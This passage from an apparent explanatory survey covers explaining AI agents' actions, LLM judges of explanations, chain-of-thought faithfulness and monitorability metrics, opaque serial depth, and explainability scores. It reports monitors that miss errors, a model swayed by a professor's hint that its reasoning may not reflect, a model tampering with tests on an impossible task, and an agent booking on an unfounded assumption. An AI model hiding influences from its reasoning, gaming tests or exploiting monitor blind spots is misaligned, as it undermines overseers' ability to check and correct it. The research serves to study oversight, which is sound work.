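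| Quality | Full method (32 explanations) | Model-filled report (31) | Direct summary (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 100% / 97% | 87% / 48% | 48% / 26% |
| Exhaustiveness | 94% / 94% | 48% / 71% | 70% / 100% |
| Language | 94% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 57% / 48% |
| Overall | 97% / 91% | 55% / 68% | 22% / 83% |

To assess faithfulness, people compared the explanation with the original trace, while the judge compared it with the full method's structured report. Exhaustiveness means the explanation includes everything essential.

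People found most of the direct summaries complete but fewer than half faithful. A reader without the trace could easily mistake an unfaithful summary for a good explanation. The model also failed to produce a direct summary for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for it to process.

The full method did much better than the direct summaries, but the human ratings cover only 12 questions. Every version used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and a stronger model might need less help to summarise a trace. The study also collected only ratings, and the vehicle experiments showed that people can rate an explanation highly without making better decisions. Nobody has tested whether readers of these explanations would catch a mistake like the one in Nadia's booking.

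### Can a language model judge explanations?

Rating explanations by hand is slow, so researchers want LLM judges to do it. In this study, the judge's ratings of the direct summaries often differed from people's. People rated 22% of the summaries positively overall, while the judge rated 83% positively.

Vineis and colleagues report three measures of agreement across all 86 explanations. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement, like the kappa in the care-robot example, but penalizes near misses less than complete contradictions.

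| Quality | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa | Explanations rated poor by people that the judge also rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 74% | 0.63 | 14 of 16 |
| Exhaustiveness | 79% | 0.28 | 9 of 25 |
| Language | 84% | 0.52 | 7 of 16 |
| Overall | 67% | 0.41 | 11 of 33 |

The judge caught nearly all of the unfaithful explanations but missed most of the incomplete ones, even though raw agreement was higher for exhaustiveness than for faithfulness. Its mistakes on faithfulness were mostly false alarms, as it rejected about 20 of the 70 explanations that people had accepted. A company could reasonably use this judge to flag possibly unfaithful explanations for a person to check, but couldn't rely on it to find incomplete ones.

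The judge probably did better on faithfulness because it could compare each explanation with a reliable report. Vineis and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed with each other, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is due to errors by the judge.

A larger sample doesn't correct for a judge's leniency. When humans rated 26 pairs, the full method beat the direct summary on exhaustiveness by 0.85 of a rating category. When the judge rated 417 pairs, the difference was only 0.07. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on agents that handle transactions, argues that researchers have mostly studied whether LLM judges rank answers as people do, and have paid too little attention to what the judges miss. It recommends measuring a judge's miss rate and using it to correct the judge's quality scores.

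An LLM judge can have high raw agreement with another check and still be almost useless. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an LLM judge and an automatic check each assessed whether the agent's answer rested on its tool results, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. The judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers, and the check accepted 20.9%. At those rates, chance alone would produce 75.4% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

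*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports better results. The researchers agreed with their judge on 41 of 50 checks of individual steps and 43 of 50 final verdicts. This level of agreement may well be good, but that depends on how many of the verdicts were positive.

### Giving the judge a known fault

Planting faults avoids the need for human ratings. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with 100 correct runs and 300 copies that each contained one fault. In 200 of the copies, the fault left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible.

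A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those of the faulty runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate for correct runs from the rate for faulty runs, which gives this judge a score of zero.

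The same model did far better when it had the full trace and instructions to check every step. It caught all 200 of these faults and didn't flag any of the 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. When Mohammadi added an invented promise to 50 replies, the model caught only 9, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence.

The false word in Nadia's run is also in the reply, where this judge was weakest. Mohammadi's judge was a 14-billion-parameter model, small and old by current standards, so a newer one might do better. A travel company could test a newer judge by planting false promises in its own agent's replies. *BabelJudge* (2026) suggests other faults to plant, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a wrong value passed to a real one, and warns that judges may prefer the longer of two runs.

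### Clear explanations that reveal little

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations that SHAP and four other methods produced for ordinary prediction models, such as one that predicts which customers will leave a phone company. On a scale from 1 to 7, the explanations averaged 5.70 for clarity, but only 3.03 for how clearly they revealed the prediction model's inner workings and 2.89 for helping someone take the right next step.

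This gap is a good reason to rate such qualities separately, but the judge may not be able to measure all of them. The same explanations scored 4.23 for faithfulness, although GPT-5.4 couldn't run the models to check. It received the explanation, some information about the case, and the names of the model type and explanation method, so it may have relied partly on each method's reputation. SHAP scored more than two points higher for faithfulness than LIME, another explanation method. The researchers also removed features in their stated order of importance and measured how the model's output changed. These results had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the faithfulness ratings.

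The ratings correlated more strongly with measures of how stable each explanation was (0.66 to 0.75). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP explanations were both more stable and more highly rated.

They also had 48 people rate some of the explanations, and found a correlation of 0.69 between the average human and LLM ratings. But this figure combines eight qualities and only four explanations. An LLM could reach a fairly high correlation by giving high ratings to the qualities people tend to rate highly, even if it couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from −0.89 to 1.0, but four explanations are too few to conclude much from either figure.

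### What Nadia, the developer and the auditor need

Nadia needs a short message, ideally before the agent pays: "The Flex fare allows date changes, but I can't find anything that says it's refundable. The only refundable fare is £320. Do you want it?"

A list of the agent's steps would probably not have helped her. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Its answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three people noticed.

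In the second study, people reviewed finished tasks using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the summaries, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. But people who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Nadia's run looks reasonable too, because searching, booking and confirming are the steps anyone would take.

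The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The method of Vineis and colleagues also organises its explanations around requirements, so it may have the same problems.

Nadia would benefit more from seeing the one assumption that could cost her £210. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for monitors that look for both the choices an agent never mentioned that matter to the user, like this one, and the evidence behind them.

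The agent's developer needs the full trace, as in the boiler case, and preferably a way to replay the run. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people building prototype agents wanted a fuller picture of how the agent would approach a task. They guessed that end users might want only the names of its actions, but Nadia could not have learned anything about her refund from the names "search" and "book".

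Comprehension questions are a good way to test a developer's tools. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, covering what the agent did, how long it took and what went wrong. They got 93% right with a new trace viewer and 80% with an existing one. A question about Nadia's run might be "Which tool result shows that the fare is refundable?", and a developer who understood the run would answer that none of them does.

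An auditor wants to know whether the agent has done the same to other customers. The auditor could start by counting Ungrounded labels on the refund requirement across all bookings, but this would miss runs in which the agent wrote down its assumption.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the records a provider keeps determine which causes anyone can later estimate. Canale and Soulis could replay runs because their simulated shop can return to exactly the same state. An auditor can't do the same with an airline that has since sold the seats, but with saved tool results and the same version of the model, they could at least have the agent make its decision again from the same information.

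### Why did the agent choose that fare?

Even a complete trace may not show why the agent booked the Flex fare after a search that gave no refund terms for it. The model may have learned from other airlines that "Flex" usually means refundable, or it may have given the price limit priority over the refund, and either would leave the same trace.

Reruns can narrow the possibilities. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run as a chain of causes and describes five ways to intervene in it. One is to have the model make the same decision again with nothing changed, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance at that step. Another is to change what a tool returned.

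Suppose the agent books the Flex fare in 18 of 20 reruns, but in only 1 of 20 when the search result lists that fare as non-refundable. The agent evidently responds to refund terms when it has them, so its mistake was to assume the fare was refundable when the terms were missing. If it also books the Flex fare much less often without the £250 limit, the limit contributed to the choice.

These tests have to follow the run to its end. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* explains that a step can have almost no direct effect on the result and still matter a great deal because it changes what the agent does next. The search didn't cost Nadia any money, but limiting it to refundable fares might have led to a different booking.

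Reruns show what the decision depends on, but not how the model reached it. The agent's notes may not show this either, because the model generated them too. For example, a note that "Flex fares are refundable" may not be what led to the booking.

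## A reasoning model: what its written reasoning reveals

Nadia's agent left only a short log, but a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which can run to thousands of words. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it often reads like a person thinking aloud.

In an invented example, Maya asks a tutoring assistant which planet has the shortest day, and adds that her teacher thinks it's Saturn. The assistant answers "Saturn". In its chain of thought, it briefly considers Jupiter, then settles on Saturn because gas giants spin quickly. But Jupiter is also a gas giant, and its day is slightly shorter. When a classmate asks the same question without mentioning the teacher, the assistant correctly answers "Jupiter". The teacher's opinion probably changed the answer Maya got, but it doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

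Maya wants to know whether to believe the answer. The company's safety team wants to find every conversation where the assistant gave way to an authority. A scientist studying the model wants to know how a remark about a teacher changed its answer from Jupiter to Saturn.

### Four properties, four levels of access

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes four properties that people often treat as one when they call a model's reasoning transparent.

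Reasoning visibility is whether an observer can see the reasoning at all. The reasoning is visible to Maya if she can open a panel and read it.

Mechanistic faithfulness is faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Li and colleagues set two conditions for it: the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text, must contain what the written step describes, and that content must help cause the answer. The remark about gas giants might meet only the first condition.

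Behavioural monitorability is whether a particular monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline.

Mechanistic localizability is whether a researcher can find a small part of the model and predictably change the behaviour by altering it. A real computation may fail this test because it is spread across the whole network.

What anyone can establish also depends on what they have access to. Li and colleagues describe four tiers:

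| Tier | What the observer gets | For Maya's question |
|---|---|---|
| I | Activations and the causal paths between them | Perhaps a signal that the teacher's remark strengthened "Saturn" |
| II | The raw chain of thought | "Jupiter is fast too… but gas giants spin quickly, so Saturn" |
| III | A processed version, such as a provider's summary | "Compared how fast the gas giants spin" |
| IV | The explanation in the finished answer | "Saturn, because gas giants spin quickly" |

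Each step down the table can lose information or add distortions. The summary leaves out the moment of doubt about Jupiter, which might have prompted Maya to check. It also makes the reasoning sound more careful than it was. Li and colleagues' own experiments cover only the first two tiers.

### A jury with the answer in front of it

Li and colleagues present two case studies in which evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In one, three models judged whether each of 200 pieces of code had a security flaw. Most of the tests concern the smallest model, DeepSeek-14B.

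To look for evidence inside the model, the researchers fed its written reasoning back into it and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations. The probes were trained to detect whether the text contained a certain step, such as identifying a vulnerability. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier trained only on the words did about as well, so the probes may show only that the activations encode the words in the text.

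In a stronger test, the researchers changed the model's activations. They took the signal that a probe used to detect the vulnerability step, fixed it at its average value, and had the model analyse the code again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to random signals. This is some evidence that the written step was connected to the verdict, but it isn't strong, because the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and the researchers could compare the two verdicts in only 36 of the cases.

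A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label in 25 of 59 cases, an accuracy of 0.42. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 0.53.

The jury erred mainly by being too lenient. Across the three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and rated most of the rest "partially correct". In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program set aside too little memory. The jury accepted this, but two human experts rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

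The figure of 0.42 doesn't show how well such juries do in general, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many monitor errors. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, though the difference wasn't significant. Still, the material was good enough to support better judgments than the jury's, since two humans who had the same material agreed moderately with each other (κ = 0.56), while the jury agreed with them only slightly (about 0.15).

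The jury's task did not depend on faithfulness either, because an analysis of code is right or wrong regardless of how the model reached it. The weak point was the jury, so a team that blamed the low score on unfaithful reasoning might waste months making the model write more.

### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

The other case study is close to Maya's situation. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. With the note, it chose the professor's answer 112 times, including on 48 questions it had got right without the note.

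GPT-5.4 acted as the monitor for 22 cases. The note had changed the answer in half of them. The monitor received the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and classified all 22 cases correctly.

But it could have done this without reading the reasoning, by checking the model's answers against the answer key. The model had given the professor's answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every other case. The safety team has no answer key for many of the questions Maya's assistant answers. The reasoning could matter a great deal there, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

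Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism with a method called activation patching. They copied activations from the run without the note into the run with it, then measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

restoration = (m_patched − m_hinted) ÷ (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the professor's. If m is 4 without the note, −2 with it, and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the lost preference. A patch that acts on the professor's influence should restore more in cases where the note changed the answer than in matched cases where it didn't.

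None of the seven tests established such a difference. A search across layers and word positions found some promising places, but follow-up tests did not confirm them. The influence may be distributed across the network, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

The written reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases the researchers examined, so it revealed more than the reasoning Maya got. But a mention doesn't prove that the professor's opinion affected the answer in the way the text describes. So although the monitor made no mistakes, nobody knows whether the reasoning was faithful.

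### What a monitorability test does

Many researchers now measure monitorability with tests that Melody Guan and others at OpenAI published in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

An intervention test changes the model's input, for example by adding a teacher's opinion, and checks whether the answers change. The monitor then reads the reasoning and tries to tell whether the new input influenced the answer.

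A process test uses problems that the model can solve only in certain known ways, such as by applying a particular theorem. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor looks for the theorem in the reasoning.

In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to find evidence of something about the model's behaviour that the testers can establish independently. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an impossible coding task. If the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor has to find evidence of the tampering.

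None of these tests measures faithfulness. A model could settle on an answer early, write out the theorem afterwards and still pass a process test. The public version of the tests is also uneven, with nine intervention datasets, two process datasets and one for outcome properties.

Researchers disagree about whether monitorability is a property of the model alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) treats it as intrinsic to the model under test, while *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a model and a monitor together. The second definition fits the evidence better, because humans and the jury in the security study got different amounts of information from the same reasoning. A monitorability score is therefore incomplete without the name of the monitor.

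### Sensitivity times specificity

Xiong and colleagues give the usual score in its simplest form:

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of swayed answers that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of unswayed answers that it leaves alone. If a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. (Researchers write it as g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean.)

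A monitor that flags every answer catches all the swayed ones, so its sensitivity is 1. But it also flags all the unswayed ones, so its specificity is 0. Because the score multiplies sensitivity by specificity, this useless monitor gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A monitor that flags nothing also gets 0.

A monitor that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.25, not zero, because its sensitivity and specificity are each 0.5. A score of 0.54 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

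### Which answers did the remark cause?

The simple formula assumes that the testers know which answers were swayed. In an intervention test they usually don't, because the model might have given the same answer anyway.

Suppose the assistant answers "Saturn" 20 times out of 100 when nobody mentions a teacher, and 80 times out of 100 when Maya's remark is included. The share of those 80 answers that the remark must have caused is at least:

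R = (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

Suppose the monitor flags 48 of the 80, or 60%. It shouldn't be expected to flag all of them, since up to a quarter may have had nothing to do with the teacher. Fu and colleagues set out the full version of Guan's score, which therefore divides the flagged share by R and caps the result at 1. This gives a corrected sensitivity of 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

The full version multiplies this by the geometric mean of two specificities. One covers runs with the remark where the model didn't answer "Saturn", and the other covers runs without the remark. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

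MonitorBench, a newer set of tests, makes the same correction for how often the intervention mattered but leaves out specificity. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives its formula, which produces 0.8 in this example. A monitor that flags every answer would get 1 ÷ 0.75, capped at a perfect score of 1, while Guan's score for the same monitor is zero. MonitorBench can still be useful for comparing several models with the same monitor, if someone has checked the monitor's false alarms separately.

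The corrected sensitivity can also overstate the monitor's true detection rate. In the example, suppose the remark caused 60 of the 80 "Saturn" answers. If all 48 flags fell on those 60, the monitor detected 80% of them. But 20 of the flags could have fallen on the 20 answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves 28 out of 60, or 47%. Fu and colleagues prove that the true detection rate lies between these two limits, and that the corrected sensitivity is always the upper one. More data wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because nobody can observe what the model would have answered in the same run without the remark.

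This can change an experiment's conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to be more open about what influenced it. On one set of logic problems, the score based on the upper limit rose by about 12 points, while the one based on the lower limit fell by about 6, so a developer who used only the first score would report an improvement that may not have happened.

Random variation can also make the intervention seem to have an effect when it has none. Testers normally drop questions where the intervention had no effect, since there is nothing for the monitor to detect. But if the model picks "Saturn" half the time with or without the remark, and testers sample only four answers in each condition, the remark will appear to have increased "Saturn" answers on 36% of questions by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reduces this problem by sampling 30 responses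 in each condition and using separate responses for choosing the questions and for scoring them.

### How much can happen between readable words?

A monitor can only use what the model writes down, so researchers have proposed a measure of how much a model could work out without writing anything.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between readable states. "Serial" means that each operation has to wait for the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two.

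The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. For the Gemma 3 family of language models, the totals range from 4,490 to 11,662. These are upper bounds, since the same calculation might be arranged with less depth.

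An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is readable, so the depth count restarts with every token. If a model instead fed its internal state back into itself for 1,000 steps before writing a token, its depth would be about 1,000 times as large.

### The same model at 28.6 and 1.1

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma doesn't fit neatly into either category. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, which anyone can read, along with a vector of numbers for each position that nobody can read directly.

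In June 2026, Engels and colleagues compared it with Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model on which it is based:

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between rounds count as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they don't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about ten times as deep as Gemma rather than 28.6 times. The ratios are also rough because they compare upper bounds. The software that calculated them also counts a sorting step that adds nothing to the real depth.

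The main uncertainty is whether people can understand the intermediate states of the computation, which Engels and colleagues call "variable transparency". They translated each vector into the tokens it favoured, removed tokens with a probability below 3%, and let the model continue with only the rest. Its results on maths, science and coding benchmarks hardly changed. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at the same position or nearby.

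This is good evidence that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the coming words. The unexplained tokens might still sometimes carry something important, and Engels and colleagues accept that their argument isn't conclusive.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would choose the higher figure. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, they count a state as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meaning comes from the model's original training on human text and similar material. DiffusionGemma's vectors don't meet this rule, even if people can translate them well. Sheffield and colleagues expect such translation to become less effective as models grow.

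Their rule is practical because a developer can apply it before training a model, when there is nothing to translate yet. But it counts ordinary tokens as readable even if training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. Both figures for DiffusionGemma can be right because one estimates how much the model could compute outside ordinary text, and the other how much it could compute beyond what current methods can translate. A developer who publishes a depth should therefore also publish the rule used to calculate it.

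### Readable snapshots, puzzling route

Someone who can read every snapshot may still not know how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues call this second kind of understanding "algorithmic transparency." DiffusionGemma has less of it than an ordinary model because any word can change in any round.

Researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and then the reasoning. In an early round, the model answered 9. It then filled in the reasoning below that answer and went back to change the 9 to 8. A reader of the finished text would see an answer followed by a justification, even though the model wrote the reasoning before the final answer.

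In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. The finished text therefore omits a digit that was necessary for the answer.

Despite all this, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable on Guan's tests. The comparison covers only six of the twelve public datasets, mostly because one or both models didn't respond enough to the interventions in the others. The responses were long enough to fill several canvases, and DiffusionGemma writes its canvases in order, like an ordinary model. It might be less monitorable when its response fits in one canvas.

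Other evidence suggests that depth is a poor substitute for testing monitorability. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token, which makes them deeper than ordinary models of the same size. Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models were systematically less monitorable, although extra loops lowered the score in some tests.

Monitorability can also fall for reasons that outsiders can't identify. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline appeared at most output lengths. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed but consider the cause unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

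### What Maya, the safety team and the scientist need

Maya needs visible reasoning she can check, but it doesn't have to be faithful. If the assistant had written that Jupiter rotates once in just under ten hours and Saturn in about ten and a half, she could look up both numbers, even if they weren't what led the model to its answer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that suit her: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The reasoning about Saturn is legible but has poor coverage, because "gas giants spin quickly" gives no reason to prefer Saturn to Jupiter. In the paper, a language model does the rating, so a company could check thousands of answers this way.

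The company shouldn't tell Maya that the assistant's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Li and colleagues say anyone making this kind of claim should list each link it depends on, from the model's computation to the written reasoning, the answer and the monitor, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. They apply this to a tutoring assistant, using the results of their professor study. With those results, a university could justify flagging swayed answers in similar cases, but could not justify presenting the reasoning to students as an account of the model's thinking.

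The safety team needs monitorability, measured for the behaviour it cares about and with the monitor it will use. It also needs the raw chain of thought, because a summary may have lost the sentence that would give the behaviour away. And it needs sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and gives way to an authority in 100 of them:

| Monitor | Score | Swayed answers caught | False alarms |
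|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.6 | 0.54 | 90 | 3,960 |
| Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.9 | 0.54 | 60 | 990 |

The scores are identical, but a team that can review about a thousand conversations a day could keep up only with the second monitor.

The scientist needs faithfulness, and also localizability if she wants to change the behaviour inside the model. Both require access to the activations, or at least experiments on the reasoning itself. A high monitorability score can't replace either. Xiong and colleagues found that training on problems with checkable answers often raised the score, but they attribute this mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to the answers depending more on the written reasoning.

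They measured that dependence separately, and the scientist could do the same for Maya's question. She would rewrite the chain of thought to give the length of Jupiter's day and conclude that Jupiter's is the shortest, then let the model finish. If it still answers "Saturn", the answer didn't depend on that reasoning.

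## Attempts at a single score

Maya, the safety team and the scientist each needed a different measurement of the same tutoring assistant. A buyer choosing between several assistants would much rather have one number for each.

Suppose twelve companies bid to supply a city council with an AI agent that processes applications for residents' parking permits. The council's buyers aren't experts on explainability and can't run user studies on twelve products. With one score, they could rank the bids, write a minimum into the contract and hold next year's version to it. A regulator could use the same minimum as a pass mark, which bank supervisors currently lack. Researchers could use the score to see whether the field is making progress. Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An objective metric for Explainable AI*, complain that papers on new explanation methods usually rely on ad hoc or subjective tests,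 which makes the methods very hard to compare.

### Counting the questions a text can answer

Sovrano and Vitali propose a score called the Degree of Explainability (DoX), based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering questions about it with the intention of producing understanding. They consider a text more explainable if it contains answers to a larger number of basic questions about the things that need explaining. Their software calculates the score from the text alone, so it needs no volunteers and gives the same result every time.

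Someone first lists the "aspects", meaning the things that need explaining. The software pairs each aspect with question words such as "why", "how" and "when". It splits the text into short statements, and a language model rates how well each statement answers each question, from 0 to 1. The software discards near-duplicates and any rating below a threshold t, then adds up the rest:

DoX = average, over all aspects a and questions q, of the sum of p(d, q, a) for statements d with p ≥ t

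Here p is the rating. (Strictly, this is the "average DoX". The plain DoX is a set of separate scores, one for each question word.)

Sovrano and Vitali give the example of a sentence saying that aspirin treats pain and inflammation because it inhibits the production of substances called prostaglandins. They use two questions, a threshold of 0.5 and made-up ratings:

| Aspect | Statement | Rating for "why" | Rating for "how" |
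|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | It treats pain and inflammation | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Aspirin | It inhibits prostaglandins | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pain | Aspirin treats it | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Inflammation | Aspirin reduces it | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Prostaglandins | Aspirin inhibits their production | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Aspirin scores 1.4 on each question, so its average is 1.4. Prostaglandins average 0.7. Pain and inflammation score 0 because their ratings are all below the threshold. The sentence's DoX is (1.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.525. With a threshold of 0.3, the DoX would be 0.7.

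A false version of the sentence, in which aspirin *increases* the production of prostaglandins, would probably score about the same, because it would still look like an answer to the same questions. Sovrano and Vitali accept that DoX doesn't test whether a text is true, and want it used alongside a measure that does. The score also has no upper limit, and longer texts usually score higher, so the agent that booked Nadia's flight could have raised its score by inventing extra reasons for choosing the Flex fare.

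### What the user studies tested

To validate DoX, Sovrano and Vitali compared it with quiz results from two of their earlier user studies. In one, 103 people used a system that decides on loan applications. About half saw only its decision and a standard explanation, while the rest could also click through to material from 58 web pages. In the other, 89 university students used a system that predicts heart disease. Each student got either a standard explanation or one of three that also drew on 103 web pages.

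| System | DoX of standard explanation | DoX with web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 0.50 | 7.45 |
| Heart disease | 0.17 | 8.65 |

People who had the web pages did significantly better, but this comparison covers only quiz questions that the standard explanation couldn't answer. People can be expected to answer more questions correctly when the material contains the answers. The scores also differed by a factor of about 15 in one study and 50 in the other. The council would be comparing explanations of roughly similar length, and these studies don't show that DoX distinguishes a good one from a mediocre one.

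Sovrano and Vitali also correlated DoX with the quiz scores. The correlations were between 0.55 and 0.63, and none was statistically significant. The analysis probably had only four data points, since that number would give their p-value of 0.38 for a correlation of 0.62. Their statement that the experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" support DoX is much too strong.

They argue more modestly that DoX is a cheap early test that can't completely replace user studies. This is reasonable, because a better interface won't supply an answer that the text doesn't contain.

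DoX scores depend heavily on the list of aspects and the language model used. In another experiment with a different list of aspects, the standard loan explanation scored 0.83 instead of 0.50, and the heart disease one scored 0.79 instead of 0.17. When a different language model did the rating, the loan explanation's score fell from 0.50 to 0.22. A vendor who could choose the list would have a lot of control over its own score, so even for an early test, the council would have to set one list and one language model for all twelve bidders.

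### Depth from 1 to 7, disclosure out of 100

In 2023, Robert Hoffman and others published a seven-level scale for the depth of a system's explanations, meaning how well they help users make sense of the system. Systems near the bottom give only hints, such as a heat map or a list of important features. Those nearer the top help users understand how the system works, why it did one thing rather than another, and what it can get wrong. When the researchers applied the scale to recent literature, many systems were still near the bottom.

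The scale gives developers a target, but it treats depth as a single dimension, although aspects such as detail and access to evidence can vary separately. It also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. The care robot that said it had reversed to let Arthur's daughter pass was answering a "why" question. A robot that displayed only an accurate battery reading would have given a shallower but more useful explanation. As with the levels of IEEE 7001, the numbers only rank systems, so a buyer can't meaningfully average them.

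The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies that develop large AI models. It has 100 indicators of what a company discloses, for instance about its training data, its use of computing power and how people use its models. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

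The index measures a company's transparency to the public, not how well its agents explain themselves. A company could publish everything about its training data and still sell the council an agent that gives applicants false reasons, while a secretive company's agent might log every record it read. The index also gives each company a single score, which is the same for all of its agents and everything they do.

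The drop from 58 to 40 also doesn't measure how much companies' behaviour changed, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and rated some companies for the first time. An index has to change to stay relevant, but each change makes it less useful for measuring progress.

### Do the metrics agree with each other?

The council's choice of metric for a property such as faithfulness, or its decision to average several, matters when the metrics rank explanations in different orders. In 2020, Richard Tomsett and others applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, to metrics for heat maps. Shanklin and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the metrics did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

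In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts, and scored the explanations with 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness. They then calculated rank correlations between the metrics.

| Faithfulness metrics | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|
| Five metrics, including a version of sufficiency | Strong with each other |
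| Sensitivity-N | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Weak, and with only one other metric |
| Monotonicity | None |
| Infidelity | None |

The loan example used a constructed case to prove that two of its three tests, sufficiency and infidelity, can rank explanations differently. In these experiments, the two tests' rankings were unrelated.

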